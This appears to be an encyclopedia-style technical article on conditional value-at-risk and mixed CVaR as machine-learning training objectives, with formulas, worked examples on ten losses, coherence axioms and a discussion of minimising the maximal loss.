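# Mixed conditional value-at-risk as a training objective

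## Average loss, worst loss and the tail between them

Conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, is the average loss over the worst-performing share of a set of examples, such as the worst tenth. Financial mathematicians developed it around 2000 to measure the risk of large investment losses. Machine learning researchers have since adopted it as a training objective, the quantity minimized during training. Mixed CVaR is a weighted average of several CVaRs, each over a different share of the examples, and it often includes the average over all of them. Both CVaR and mixed CVaR lie between the average loss and the maximal loss, two older objectives whose weaknesses motivate their use.

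### Models, losses and training

A model here is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes an input, such as an image or the details of a loan application, and returns a prediction. In supervised learning, each training example pairs an input with the correct answer, and a loss function compares the prediction with that answer and returns a number that is larger for worse predictions. For predicting a quantity, a standard choice is the squared difference between the prediction and the correct answer. For classification, a standard choice is cross-entropy, which Royset (2022), in *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization*, writes as minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct class. The loss on an example is about 0.1 if that probability is 90% and about 6 if it is 0.25%.

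The most direct loss for a classifier is the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong classification and 0 for a right one. Its average over a dataset is the error rate. Gradient-based training cannot use the zero-one loss because a small change in the parameters usually leaves every classification unchanged, so the loss gives no direction in which to improve. Practitioners therefore minimise a smoother surrogate loss, such as cross-entropy, that tends to fall as the classifications get better. The hinge loss, used in support vector machines, has a kink but serves the same purpose. Gotoh and Takeda, in *CVaR Minimizations in Support Vector Machines*, describe machine learning in general as minimising such a surrogate, usually with an added penalty on the parameters.

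Write $\ell_i(w)$ for the loss on example $i$ when the parameters have the value $w$. With $n$ training examples, ordinary training looks for the $w$ that minimises the average loss,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i(w).$$

This is called empirical risk minimisation. The hope is that a model with a low average loss on the training examples will also have a low average loss on new ones, and statistical theory supports this when both sets of examples come from the same source.

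For any fixed $w$, the $n$ examples give a distribution of $n$ losses, perhaps with many small values and a few large ones. Training has to reduce this distribution to a single number that an optimiser can minimise. The average is the usual choice, but Holland and Tanabe (2021), in *Learning criteria going beyond the usual risk*, argue that there is little reason to prefer it besides technical convenience and historical precedent. One could also minimise the median, the maximum, or some weighted sum of the sorted losses. The appropriate choice depends on what kind of loss distribution the designer wants, and it is a separate decision from the choice of model or loss function.

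### Ten losses

The following ten losses will serve as the running example:

0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.8, 1.4, 6.0

The ten losses have an average of 1.0 and a maximum of 6.0, and the worst two average 3.7. Suppose they are cross-entropy losses from a two-class classifier. The classifier makes an error when it gives the correct class a probability below one half, which corresponds to a loss above about 0.69. The last three examples are therefore errors, and the average zero-one loss is 0.3. The zero-one loss treats those three alike, although the model gave the correct class a probability of 45% in the first of them and 0.25% in the last.

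The average of 1.0 describes these losses poorly. Eight of the ten are below it, the median is 0.35, and a single example accounts for 60% of the total. A model with a loss of exactly 1.0 on every example would have the same average, but its users would see consistently mediocre results and no terrible ones.

Real losses can differ in the same way. *World Models with Predictable Long-Horizon Marginals* (2026), *World Models with Predictable Long-Horizon Marginals* (2026)

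 reports the losses of a learned simulator on several simulated control tasks by median, mean, maximum and the fraction above a cutoff. On the task Swimmer the median loss was about 14 million and 97% of the losses exceeded ten, so the model fitted badly almost everywhere. On Reacher the median was near 0.85, and the trouble lay in a small number of extreme losses. A large average could come from either pattern.

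Whether the difference matters depends on the use. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical treatment policy, which should work well across patients but also spare each patient a disastrous outcome. Holland and Tanabe add cases where the large losses fall on particular people or conditions: rare classes, under-represented groups, and situations that become more common after training.

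An alternative is to minimise the maximal loss. This gives a guarantee for every training example, and Royset considers it suitable when there is little information about how likely the various outcomes are. However, the maximum depends on only one example. If the loss of 1.4 rose to 5.8, the maximum would stay at 6.0, but deleting the last example would lower it to 1.4. If that example is mislabelled, the model was right to give the recorded class a probability of 0.25%, and minimising the maximum would focus training entirely on making the model repeat the mistake. Where losses can be arbitrarily large, as under a normal or exponential distribution, the worst case is infinite for every choice of parameters, so minimising it cannot distinguish a good model from a bad one.

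### The threshold and the tail

The tail is the set of examples with the highest losses, and the tail share, alpha, is the fraction of the dataset it contains. CVaR is the average loss over the tail. With ten examples and alpha = 0.2, the tail has two examples, with losses 1.4 and 6.0, so CVaR is 3.7. At alpha = 1, the tail is the whole dataset and CVaR equals the average loss. For alpha close to 0, CVaR equals the maximum loss.

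For tail share alpha, the boundary of the tail is the quantile of the losses at level 1 − alpha, known in finance as value-at-risk. This threshold is the smallest value such that at least a fraction 1 − alpha of the losses are at or below it. In the example, the threshold for alpha = 0.2 is 0.8, since eight of the ten losses are at or below 0.8.

A threshold is itself a summary of the loss distribution, so one could try to minimise it directly, but it does not show how bad the losses above it are. The table shows how the four summaries respond to changes in the ten losses.

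| Losses | Average | Threshold, alpha = 0.2 | CVaR, alpha = 0.2 | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ten losses | 1.0 | 0.8 | 3.7 | 6.0 |
| All ten equal to 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1.4 raised to 5.8 | 1.44 | 0.8 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| 6.0 raised to 60 | 6.4 | 0.8 | 30.7 | 60 |

The original ten losses look better than ten losses of 1.0 when judged by the threshold, even after the worst of them grows tenfold. Royset gives another example, with two random losses that have the same average and standard deviation. The first can reach 1, while the second never exceeds 1/3. At a tail share of 0.2, their thresholds are 0.106 and 0.122, which slightly favours the first, but their CVaRs are 0.404 and 0.230, which clearly favours the second.

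The last row of the table also shows that one corrupted example can move CVaR a long way, even though CVaR depends less on a single example than the maximum does. Laguel, Pillutla and colleagues, who use CVaR to train models that hold up when the data change, assume that someone has already removed the outliers, so that the remaining extreme examples are worth learning from. Their paper *Superquantiles at Work* (2022) includes a small experiment that shows the benefits and drawbacks that training on the tail can have. They generated data in which 80% of the points followed one quadratic curve, with noise, and 20% followed a quite different one. They then fitted one quadratic model by ordinary least squares and another by minimising the CVaR of the squared errors at a tail share of 0.1.

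| Size of the prediction error | Average-loss training | CVaR training |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7.23 | 10.62 |
| 80th percentile | 9.73 | 13.94 |
| 90th percentile | 17.29 | 15.93 |
| 95th percentile | 24.00 | 17.83 |

The largest errors shrank considerably, but the mean error rose by almost half, and even the 80th percentile error got worse. No single curve can fit both groups in this toy problem, so some conflict between them was inevitable, and the size of the trade-off could be very different on other datasets.

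A mixed CVaR is a weighted average of CVaRs at several tail shares. For example, half average loss and half CVaR at alpha = 0.2 gives 2.35 on the ten losses. Every example then has some influence on training, and the worst ones have more. *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization* (Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev, 2008) suggests such mixtures when the model of the extreme tail is unreliable.

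### From portfolio risk to machine learning

Before CVaR, banks and investment firms used value-at-risk, the loss that a portfolio exceeds with at most a small chosen probability. It ignores how large the losses beyond that threshold are. Royset illustrates the consequences with an investor who divides a million dollars between two independent instruments. Each loses two dollars per dollar invested with probability 0.1 and otherwise gains one. If the investor puts everything into one instrument, value-at-risk at a tail share of 0.1 is a gain of a million dollars, because the 10% chance of losing two million falls just beyond the threshold. An even split reduces the chance of losing two million to 1%, yet value-at-risk rises to a loss of half a million. CVaR reverses the ranking, with a loss of two million for the single instrument and 0.65 million for the split.

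*Optimization of conditional value-at-risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2000) introduced the name conditional value-at-risk (CVaR). For losses with a continuous distribution, CVaR is the expected loss given that the loss reaches the value-at-risk, hence the word "conditional". Averages beyond a quantile were already in use, and the paper lists mean excess loss, mean shortfall and tail VaR as other names. Its main contribution was a practical way to minimise CVaR, and its abstract mentions uses outside finance. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) extended the theory to distributions with jumps, including finite samples. Machine learning needs this extension because a training set is a finite sample.

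Conditional value-at-risk is also called expected shortfall, average value-at-risk or superquantile. The original definitions differed slightly, but Royset now accepts these names as synonyms. "Superquantile" was coined to free the concept from financial vocabulary, and it is common in papers on optimisation and statistics.

The move into machine learning began with classifiers. Gotoh and Takeda (2004), in *A Linear Classification Model Based on Conditional Geometric Score*, built a two-class linear classifier by applying CVaR to the distances between data points and the boundary that separates the classes. They proved that it was equivalent, under some parameter settings, to the existing ν-support vector machine. Takeda and Sugiyama (2008), in *ν-Support Vector Machine as Conditional Value-at-Risk Minimization*, then showed that an extended version of that method minimises exactly a CVaR,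 so some machine learning researchers had already been minimising one. The loss is the margin error, which is the signed distance of an example from the boundary, positive when the example is on the wrong side, and the parameter ν is the tail share. The original "hard-margin" support vector machine minimises the margin error of the single worst example, and Takeda and Sugiyama present the CVaR version as a way to make it less sensitive to an outlier.

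Interest revived around 2020, with a different emphasis. Laguel and colleagues describe uses in training models for changed conditions, fairness, reinforcement learning, and federated learning, where many users' devices train one model together without pooling their data. Some of this work uses the name "average top-k loss" for the mean of the k largest losses in a dataset. If the dataset has n losses, this is the CVaR at tail share k/n, which equals the average loss when k = n and the maximum loss when k = 1.

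### Two conventions for alpha

Below, alpha is the share of worst examples. Many papers instead use alpha for the share of the distribution below the threshold. Rockafellar and Uryasev's 1999 preprint gives 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 as the usual levels, which correspond to tail shares of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.01. Royset follows the same practice.

Recent machine learning papers use both conventions. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) defines alpha as the tail probability, as here, and Löhr and colleagues do the same with the letter tau. In *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling* (2026), CVaR at level 0.9 is instead the average over the hardest 10% of tasks. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Set-Input Optimization-Valued Objectives* (2026) reports results at alpha = 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95, meaning the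 largest 80%, 50%, 20% and 5% of losses.

A level of 0.95 usually shows which convention a paper uses, because few people would average over the worst 95% of losses. Levels nearer the middle are easier to misread. On the ten losses, "CVaR at 0.2" is 3.7 if the level is the fraction of losses averaged, and 1.225 if it is the fraction left out. Subtracting the level from one converts between the conventions. Papers that use gains instead of losses, as is common in finance and reinforcement learning, also need a change of sign, because their bad outcomes are in the low tail.

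## Conditional value-at-risk as a loss function

Three formulas give the same CVaR. The first averages the worst alpha share of the losses, the second minimises an expression over a trial threshold, and the third maximises a weighted loss over the possible weights on the examples. *Superquantile-based learning* (Laguel, Malick and Harchaoui, 2022) presents all three as training objectives. The average is the natural definition, but algorithms and proofs mostly use the other two formulas.

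### The tail average

Sort the losses from largest to smallest, $\ell_{(1)} \ge \ell_{(2)} \ge \dots \ge \ell_{(n)}$, and let $k$ be the whole part of $\alpha n$. Then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\frac{1}{\alpha n}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ell_{(i)}+(\alpha n-k)\,\ell_{(k+1)}\right].$$

The last term matters only when $\alpha n$ is not a whole number. On the ten losses at alpha = 0.2, $\alpha n$ is 2 and the formula gives 3.7, as before. At alpha = 0.25 the tail has to hold two and a half examples, so the third-worst loss, 0.8, counts by half:

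$$\frac{6.0+1.4+0.5\times 0.8}{2.5}=3.12.$$

CVaR is a weighted average of the threshold and the mean of the losses above it. Many short descriptions give it as only the mean of the losses above the threshold, which Sarykalin and colleagues warn is wrong in general. In the example, the threshold at alpha = 0.25 is 0.8. The two losses above it average 3.7 but make up only 20% of the examples. Including the loss at the threshold raises the share to 30% and lowers the average to 2.73, so no set of whole examples makes up 25%. Rockafellar and Uryasev get a tail of exactly 25% by splitting the probability at the threshold and assigning only part of it to the tail, which gives a CVaR of 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 3.7 = 3.12.

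Ties cause the same problem even when $\alpha n$ is whole. Suppose alpha is 0.2 and the loss of 0.8 rises to 1.4, so that two examples have that loss. The threshold is now 1.4. Only the loss of 6.0 lies above it, and the three losses at or above it average 2.93. CVaR is still 3.7, because the tail consists of the 6.0 and either one of the two tied losses.

*On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* first defines CVaR as the expected loss given that the loss is at or above the threshold, then gives the threshold formula described below and builds its theory on that formula. The two definitions agree for continuous distributions, but on the ten losses at alpha = 0.2, the conditional average is 2.73 and the threshold formula gives 3.7.

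Counting the boundary example fractionally also makes CVaR continuous in alpha. As alpha rises from 0.2 to 0.3, CVaR falls smoothly from 3.7 to 2.73, while the mean of the losses strictly above the threshold stays at 3.7 until alpha reaches 0.3 and then drops all at once. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2002) proves continuity by showing that CVaR is the average of the thresholds at all tail shares between 0 and alpha. At alpha = 0.25, the threshold is 6.0 over the first 0.1, 1.4 over the next 0.1 and 0.8 over the last 0.05, which again averages 3.12. The name "average value-at-risk" comes from this representation.

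### The threshold formula

In 2000 Rockafellar and Uryasev showed how to compute CVaR without first finding the tail. For parameters $w$,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(w)=\min_{t}\left\{t+\frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(\ell_i(w)-t,\,0)\right\}.$$

Here $t$ is a trial threshold. The expression adds $t$ to 1/alpha times the average excess over $t$. The table gives its value on the ten losses for several choices of $t$.

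| Trial threshold t | Value at alpha = 0.2 | Value at alpha = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.5 | 3.85 | 3.18 |
| 0.8 | 3.70 | 3.12 |
| 1.0 | 3.70 | 3.16 |
| 1.4 | 3.70 | 3.24 |
| 2.0 | 4.00 | 3.60 |
| 6.0 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

To see why the minimum is CVaR, let $m$ be the number of losses above $t$. A small increase in $t$ raises the first term by that amount and lowers each of the $m$ positive excesses by the same amount, so the slope of the expression is $1-m/(\alpha n)$. The slope is negative while more than $\alpha n$ losses lie above $t$ and positive once fewer do. The minimum is therefore at the point where the number of losses above $t$ passes $\alpha n$, which is the threshold. With $t$ at that point, the expression rearranges to

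$$\frac{1}{\alpha n}\left[\sum_{\ell_i>t}\ell_i+(\alpha n-m)\,t\right].$$

This counts every loss above the threshold in full and fills the remaining $\alpha n-m$ places with losses equal to the threshold, so the result is exactly the tail average. The argument holds without special treatment of fractions or ties. Rockafellar and Uryasev proved the result for general distributions in 2002.

At alpha = 0.2, every $t$ from 0.8 to 1.4 gives the minimum, because exactly two losses lie above any value in that range. At alpha = 0.25, no $t$ can have 2.5 losses above it, so 0.8 is the only minimiser.

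For training, the main benefit is that one can minimise over $w$ and $t$ together:

$$\min_{w,\,t}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[t+\frac{1}{\alpha}\max(\ell_i(w)-t,\,0)\right].$$

This is an ordinary average over examples with one extra parameter, and it requires no sorting. Minimising it also gives the threshold, although the optimiser may return a somewhat larger $t$ where the minimum is flat. If the losses are linear in the parameters, the problem becomes a linear programme when each maximum is replaced by an auxiliary variable constrained to be at least zero and at least $\ell_i(w)-t$. The formula also allows CVaR to serve as a constraint when minimising the average loss, because CVaR is at or below a given limit if the expression is within that limit for at least one $t$.

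Rockafellar (2007), in *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty*, points out that the CVaR minimisation is equivalent to the basic formula of quantile regression, which statisticians already used to predict a chosen percentile of an outcome. They wanted the minimising $t$ and paid little attention to the minimum value, which is the CVaR.

### The weight-cap form

CVaR is also the largest weighted loss that one can obtain when no example may receive too much weight:

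$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(w)=\max_{q}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}q_i\,\ell_i(w),\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n}q_i=1,\qquad 0\le q_i\le\frac{1}{\alpha n}.$$

Moving weight from a smaller loss to a larger one increases the total, so the total is maximized by assigning the worst example as much weight as the cap allows, then the next worst, until the weight runs out. At alpha = 0.2, the cap is 0.5 and the two worst examples use all the weight. At alpha = 0.25, the cap is 0.4, which leaves 0.2 for the third-worst.

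| Loss | Weight in the average loss | Weight at alpha = 0.2 | Weight at alpha = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 1.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Each of the other seven | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The weighted totals are again 3.7 and 3.12. Filling in the weights from the worst example downwards gives the tail average, including its fractional term, so this formula agrees with the other two.

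There is also a direct link to the threshold formula. For any permitted weights $q$ and any number $t$,

$$\sum_i q_i\ell_i=t+\sum_i q_i(\ell_i-t)\le t+\frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_i\max(\ell_i-t,\,0).$$

The equality holds because the weights sum to one. The inequality holds because replacing negative differences with zero, and then raising every weight to the cap, cannot lower the sum. So no weighted loss exceeds any value of the threshold expression, and the largest weighted loss and the smallest value of the threshold expression both equal CVaR. Optimisation theorists call this duality. Any permitted weights give a lower bound on CVaR and any trial threshold gives an upper bound, so the two can be used to check a computation.

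The weights describe an alternative distribution over the training examples, and the cap means that no example can become more than 1/alpha times as likely as before. *Generalized Deviations in Risk Analysis* (Rockafellar, Uryasev and Zabarankin) states the same condition as a ratio of new to old probability that lies between 0 and 1/alpha and averages one. Minimising CVaR thus means minimising the expected loss under the worst distribution within this limit. This is a form of distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which trains against the worst distribution in a set near the training data, and *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020) treats it as one. The weights can also be read as subpopulations, which leads to the uses in fairness discussed later. However, the set contains only reweightings of the existing examples, so CVaR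 does not directly protect against inputs unlike any in the training data.

### The gradient

Gradient-based training needs to know how CVaR changes with the parameters. Suppose $\alpha n$ is whole and there is a gap between the smallest loss in the tail and the largest loss outside it. A small enough change in $w$ then leaves the same examples in the tail. CVaR is locally the average of a fixed set of losses, and its gradient is the average of their gradients:

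$$\nabla\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(w)=\frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i\in\text{tail}}\nabla\ell_i(w).$$

Each tail example has weight $1/(\alpha n)$ and every other example has weight zero. If $\alpha n$ is not an integer, the boundary example gets the remaining weight. These are the gradient weights in the table above. The threshold $t$ also changes with $w$, but this adds nothing to the gradient because $t$ minimizes the threshold expression, so a small change in $t$ has no first-order effect.

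At alpha = 0.2, an exact gradient step uses two of the ten examples, with five times their usual weight. The examples with losses of 6.0 and 1.4 are weighted equally, though the gradient of the first may be larger. The other eight have no influence on the step unless their losses rise enough to reach the tail. CVaR training could therefore make the 80th percentile error worse in the curve-fitting experiment described earlier, because errors at that level were outside the tail when the tail share was 0.1.

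When examples tie at the boundary, CVaR can have a kink. In the version of the ten losses with two examples at 1.4, with alpha still at 0.2, a small parameter change $s$ might move one tied loss to $1.4+s$ and the other to $1.4-s$. The larger of the two is always in the tail, so CVaR is $3.7+|s|/2$, which rises in both directions and has no gradient at $s=0$. For convex losses, Laguel and colleagues give all the valid slopes at such a point. The examples above the threshold keep their full weight of $1/(\alpha n)$, and the tied examples can share the remaining weight in any proportions. Each division gives a subgradient, which convex optimisation methods can use in place of a gradient. In this example, an even split gives the tied pair a combined slope of zero.

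Minimising CVaR tends to create exact ties, because it pushes the worst losses down towards those just below the boundary. One remedy is to subtract a small penalty for uneven weights inside the weight-cap maximisation. This changes the objective slightly, but it makes the best weights unique and gives the objective a gradient wherever the individual losses have one. Laguel and colleagues implement this in a Python package and show that finding the weights takes time proportional to the number of examples, much like finding a quantile. The exact calculation still requires the loss of every example in the dataset at every step, and estimating the gradient from small batches introduces a bias.

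### The four coherence axioms

In the late 1990s Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath proposed axioms that a sensible measure of financial risk should satisfy, and called measures that satisfy them "coherent". Let $a$ and $b$ be two lists of losses on the same examples, and let $c$ be a constant.

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Monotone | If $a_i\le b_i$ for every example, then CVaR(a) ≤ CVaR(b) |
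| Translation | CVaR(a + c) = CVaR(a) + c |
| Scaling | CVaR(ca) = c CVaR(a) for c > 0 |
| Subadditive | CVaR(a + b) ≤ CVaR(a) + CVaR(b) |

All four properties follow from the weight-cap form. For any fixed weights, the weighted loss satisfies them, the last with equality. Taking the maximum over the weights preserves the first three but turns the last into an inequality, because the weights that are worst for $a$ may not be the worst for $b$.

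In training, monotonicity means that a change which improves some examples and harms none can never raise the objective. Some common objectives violate this. Rockafellar gives the example of the average plus a multiple of the standard deviation. If ten losses all equal 1, the average plus one standard deviation is 1. Reducing one of the losses to 0 lowers the average to 0.9 but raises the standard deviation to 0.3, so the objective rises to 1.2 and an optimiser would reject the change.

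By the translation axiom, dropping a constant shared by every example's loss changes neither the best parameters nor the gradient. Constants that differ between examples don't affect average-loss training either, but under CVaR they can change which examples are in the tail. When losses from different sources or tasks have different baselines, an example that is hard for every model can therefore stay in the tail permanently.

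Scaling means that the best parameters don't depend on the units of the loss. Measuring cross-entropy in bits instead of natural logarithms, for example, changes the size of the gradients, so the learning rate may need adjusting, but the best parameters stay the same. Scaling has the least support of the axioms. Rockafellar reports that researchers have questioned it on several grounds, and his broader definition of coherence omits it.

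Subadditivity comes from finance, where it means that combining two portfolios should not create extra risk. In training, it applies to losses with several parts, such as an object detector's errors in naming an object and in locating it. The CVaR of the total loss is at most the sum of the CVaRs of its parts, so limiting the CVaR of each part also limits the CVaR of the total.

The threshold is not subadditive. With ten examples and alpha = 0.1, let part $a$ be 1 on the first example and 0 elsewhere, and let part $b$ be 1 on the second example and 0 elsewhere. Each part has a threshold of 0, but their sum has a threshold of 1. The plain average of losses at or above the threshold also fails, since it is 0.1 for each part and 1 for the sum. CVaR is 1 in all three cases, which satisfies subadditivity. Acerbi and Tasche stress that a tail average can lose coherence on discrete data if it is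 defined carelessly at the boundary.

### Convexity in the parameters

A function is convex if its value at any weighted average of two points is at most the same weighted average of its values at those points. Every local minimum of a convex training objective is also a global minimum, so an optimiser cannot get stuck at a poor local minimum.

If every $\ell_i(w)$ is convex, so is CVaR, because it is a maximum of weighted sums of the losses with non-negative weights. Each such sum is convex, and so is a maximum of convex functions. Linear regression with squared loss and logistic regression both have convex losses. Rockafellar and Uryasev also prove that the threshold expression is jointly convex in $w$ and $t$, so the problem stays convex when $t$ is added as a parameter. Neural network losses are generally not convex in the parameters, and neither is their CVaR. The gradient formula still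 holds for them away from ties, and the four axioms still hold because they concern only the losses.

Minimising the threshold directly can be a non-convex problem even when the loss on each example is convex. Consider a model that predicts a single number $w$ for two examples whose correct answers are −1 and 1, with squared losses $(w+1)^2$ and $(w-1)^2$. At alpha = 0.5 the threshold is the smaller of the two losses. It is 0 at $w=-1$ and $w=1$ but 1 at $w=0$, so it has two separate minima. At either minimum the model fits one example perfectly and has a loss of 4 on the other, which the threshold does not reflect. CVaR is the larger loss, $(1+|w|)^2$, which is convex and has its only minimum at $w=0$.

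The threshold can still be a useful objective. Sarykalin and colleagues reported in 2008 that their software could optimise it in problems with thousands of variables and hundreds of thousands of scenarios. They also consider it an advantage, when the data contain outliers, that extreme losses do not affect the threshold. If one of the two answers above were a recording error, a model fitted to the other answer alone would be better than the compromise at zero, though with only two examples neither objective would show which answer to ignore.

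## From the average loss to the maximal loss

The tail share determines where CVaR lies between the average loss and the maximal loss. On the ten losses, it takes these values as the tail shrinks:

| Tail share | Examples in the tail | Their total loss | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10.0 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 9.8 | 1.23 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 9.1 | 1.82 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 8.2 | 2.73 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 7.4 | 3.70 |
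| 0.1 | 1 | 6.0 | 6.00 |

Most of the rise comes at small tail shares. When alpha is 0.1, which is 1/n, the tail is the single worst example. Reducing alpha further has no effect, because the tail is then a fraction of that example.

When the level is the share of losses left out, the average loss is at level 0 and the maximal loss is at level (n − 1)/n. *A Model-Based Method for Minimizing CVaR and Beyond* (Meng and Gower, 2023) uses this convention and places the maximal loss correctly, but it puts the average loss at level 1/n. On the ten losses, that level leaves out one loss of 0.1 and gives a CVaR of 1.1. The slip comes from applying the conditional-average definition to a finite sample.

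### Why CVaR never decreases as the tail shrinks

The shortest proof that CVaR cannot fall as alpha decreases uses the weight-cap form. Lowering alpha raises the cap 1/(αn), so every weighting that was allowed before is still allowed, and the maximum over a larger set cannot be smaller. The threshold formula gives a second proof. The average excess over a threshold is never negative, so dividing it by a smaller alpha cannot lower the expression at any threshold, and therefore cannot lower its minimum. CVaR is constant between two tail shares only if all the losses in the larger tail are equal.

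There is also a limit on how fast it can rise. If the losses are non-negative, the tail's total is at most the total over all examples, so

$$\text{average loss}\ \le\ \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\ \le\ \frac{\text{average loss}}{\alpha}.$$

At alpha = 0.5 the ten losses come close to the upper limit, with 1.82 against 2.

These results hold for a fixed model. When training picks a different model at each tail share, the average loss of the chosen model need not change steadily. Suppose there are three training examples and three candidate models:

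| Model | Losses | Average | CVaR, alpha = 2/3 | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.2, 0, 0 | 1.40 | 2.10 | 4.2 |
| B | 3, 1, 1 | 1.67 | 2.00 | 3.0 |
| C | 2.5, 2, 0 | 1.50 | 2.25 | 2.5 |

Training selects A on the average loss, B at alpha = 2/3 and C on the maximum loss. B has the highest average loss of the three, so moving from alpha = 2/3 to the maximum would improve both the average and the worst case. Several tail shares are therefore worth trying.

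### The case for the maximal loss

In *Minimizing the Maximal Loss*, Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler (2016) gave three reasons for the popularity of the average loss and set out to answer them. The average loss suits training on a few examples at a time, very low training loss often seems pointless because it may not carry over to new data, and the maximal loss is sensitive to outliers.

Their main argument concerns data that mix typical examples with rare ones. If 1% of the examples are rare, a classifier with a 1% error rate may get every rare example wrong. They use face detection as an example. A classifier can learn from typical images to look for an oval shape, eyes, a nose and a mouth, but those images don't show whether a watermelon with eye-like marks counts as a face. It can learn to handle such cases from a few unusual images.

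They proved a theorem about how many training examples this takes. Let λ be the share of rare examples and ε the error rate allowed on each kind. Let $H$ be the set of available classifiers and $H_1$ those with an error of at most ε on typical examples. VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a measure of how varied a set of classifiers is. Leaving out constants and a term for the confidence level, the number needed is

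$$\frac{\mathrm{VC}(H)\log(1/\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}+\frac{\mathrm{VC}(H_1)\log(1/c)}{c\,\lambda}.$$

Here $c$ is defined so that every classifier in $H_1$ has an error on rare examples of either at most ε or more than $c$. A naive estimate of the sample size would be VC(H)/(λε). The theorem improves on it because the typical examples have already ruled out most classifiers, and any remaining classifier that is wrong about rare examples errs often enough to be detected. In the paper's face example, each wrong rule fails on at least an eighth of the rare images, so $c$ is 1/8. With ε = 0.001, replacing ε by $c$ reduces the number of rare examples needed by a factor of 125, ignoring logarithmic factors.

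The theorem covers any classifier that makes no errors on the training set, however it was found. If some parameters give zero loss on every example, the average and the maximal loss have the same minimisers. The argument therefore supports fitting the rare examples, but the case for using the maximal loss to do so depends on it fitting them faster than the average loss does.

Their algorithm, Focused Online Learning, treats training as a game between a sampler and a learner. The sampler keeps a weight on each example. Half of the time it picks an example uniformly at random, and otherwise in proportion to the weights. The learner, which can be ordinary gradient descent, takes a step on that example. The sampler then increases the example's weight exponentially in its loss, and by more if the example was unlikely to be picked. Examples that the model keeps getting wrong therefore come up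 more often. In one constructed two-dimensional problem, rare examples have frequency $\varepsilon$ and the feature needed to classify them has size $a$. Gradient descent on the average hinge loss needs at least on the order of $1/(a\varepsilon)$ steps, while the focused algorithm needs about $1/a + 1/\varepsilon$. If $a$ and $\varepsilon$ are both 0.001, gradient descent needs at least a million steps and the focused algorithm needs two thousand, ignoring constants and logarithms.

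Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler cut small patches from 30,000 photographs and trained a convolutional network with about 710,000 weights to tell faces from other patches.

| Training method | Passes over the data | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focused algorithm | about 30 | 0 | 0.14% |
| Gradient descent on the average loss | 14,000 | 0.13% | 0.35% |

The focused algorithm's test error is from pass 27. Gradient descent slowed down because it picked examples uniformly. At an error rate of 0.13%, only one example in 769 is still misclassified, so most uniformly picked batches of 64 contain none. About half of each batch picked by the focused algorithm is useful.

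However, they had first trained another network and removed every patch it misclassified. This guaranteed that a perfect classifier existed, but also removed most of the mislabelled patches and perhaps some of the hardest faces. The result is good evidence of faster training on clean data but provides little evidence about noisy data.

Some recent work still minimises the maximum, partly for computational reasons. Enaieh and Fercoq (2026), in *Exploiting Subgradient Sparsity in Max-Plus Neural Networks*, study networks that take maxima where ordinary networks take sums. At initialisation, the gradient of the average loss involved 82% of the parameters, against 4.8% for the loss on one image, so an update that uses only the worst example takes little computation. They also prove that a maximal cross-entropy below log 2, about 0.69, implies perfect training accuracy.

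In other settings, learning from one item at a time is a drawback. *The Simulacrum* (2026) trains a forecasting model on many simulated processes and describes directly minimising the worst process's loss as unstable, because only one process contributes to each update. It replaces the maximum with a smooth approximation, the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, which gives every process some weight.

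### The objection from outliers

Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler propose two remedies for the maximal loss's sensitivity to outliers. One is to train on a small random sample, in the hope that it contains rare examples but no outliers. In their worked case, this succeeds with at least 97% probability if there are about 4,600 rare examples for every outlier and the sample is at most 1% of the data. Few datasets are likely to be that clean. The other remedy is to let training ignore a limited number of examples. Methods for discarding outliers develop this idea further.

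Averaging over a larger tail is a milder remedy. Fan, Lyu and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Average Top-k Loss*, proposed training on the average top-k loss, which is CVaR at alpha = k/n. They write it, up to a constant factor, as

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\left\{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(\ell_i-\lambda,\,0)+\frac{k}{n}\lambda\right\}.$$

This is the threshold formula multiplied by alpha, with λ now denoting the threshold. Fan and colleagues interpret it as subtracting λ from the loss on each example and setting negative results to zero.

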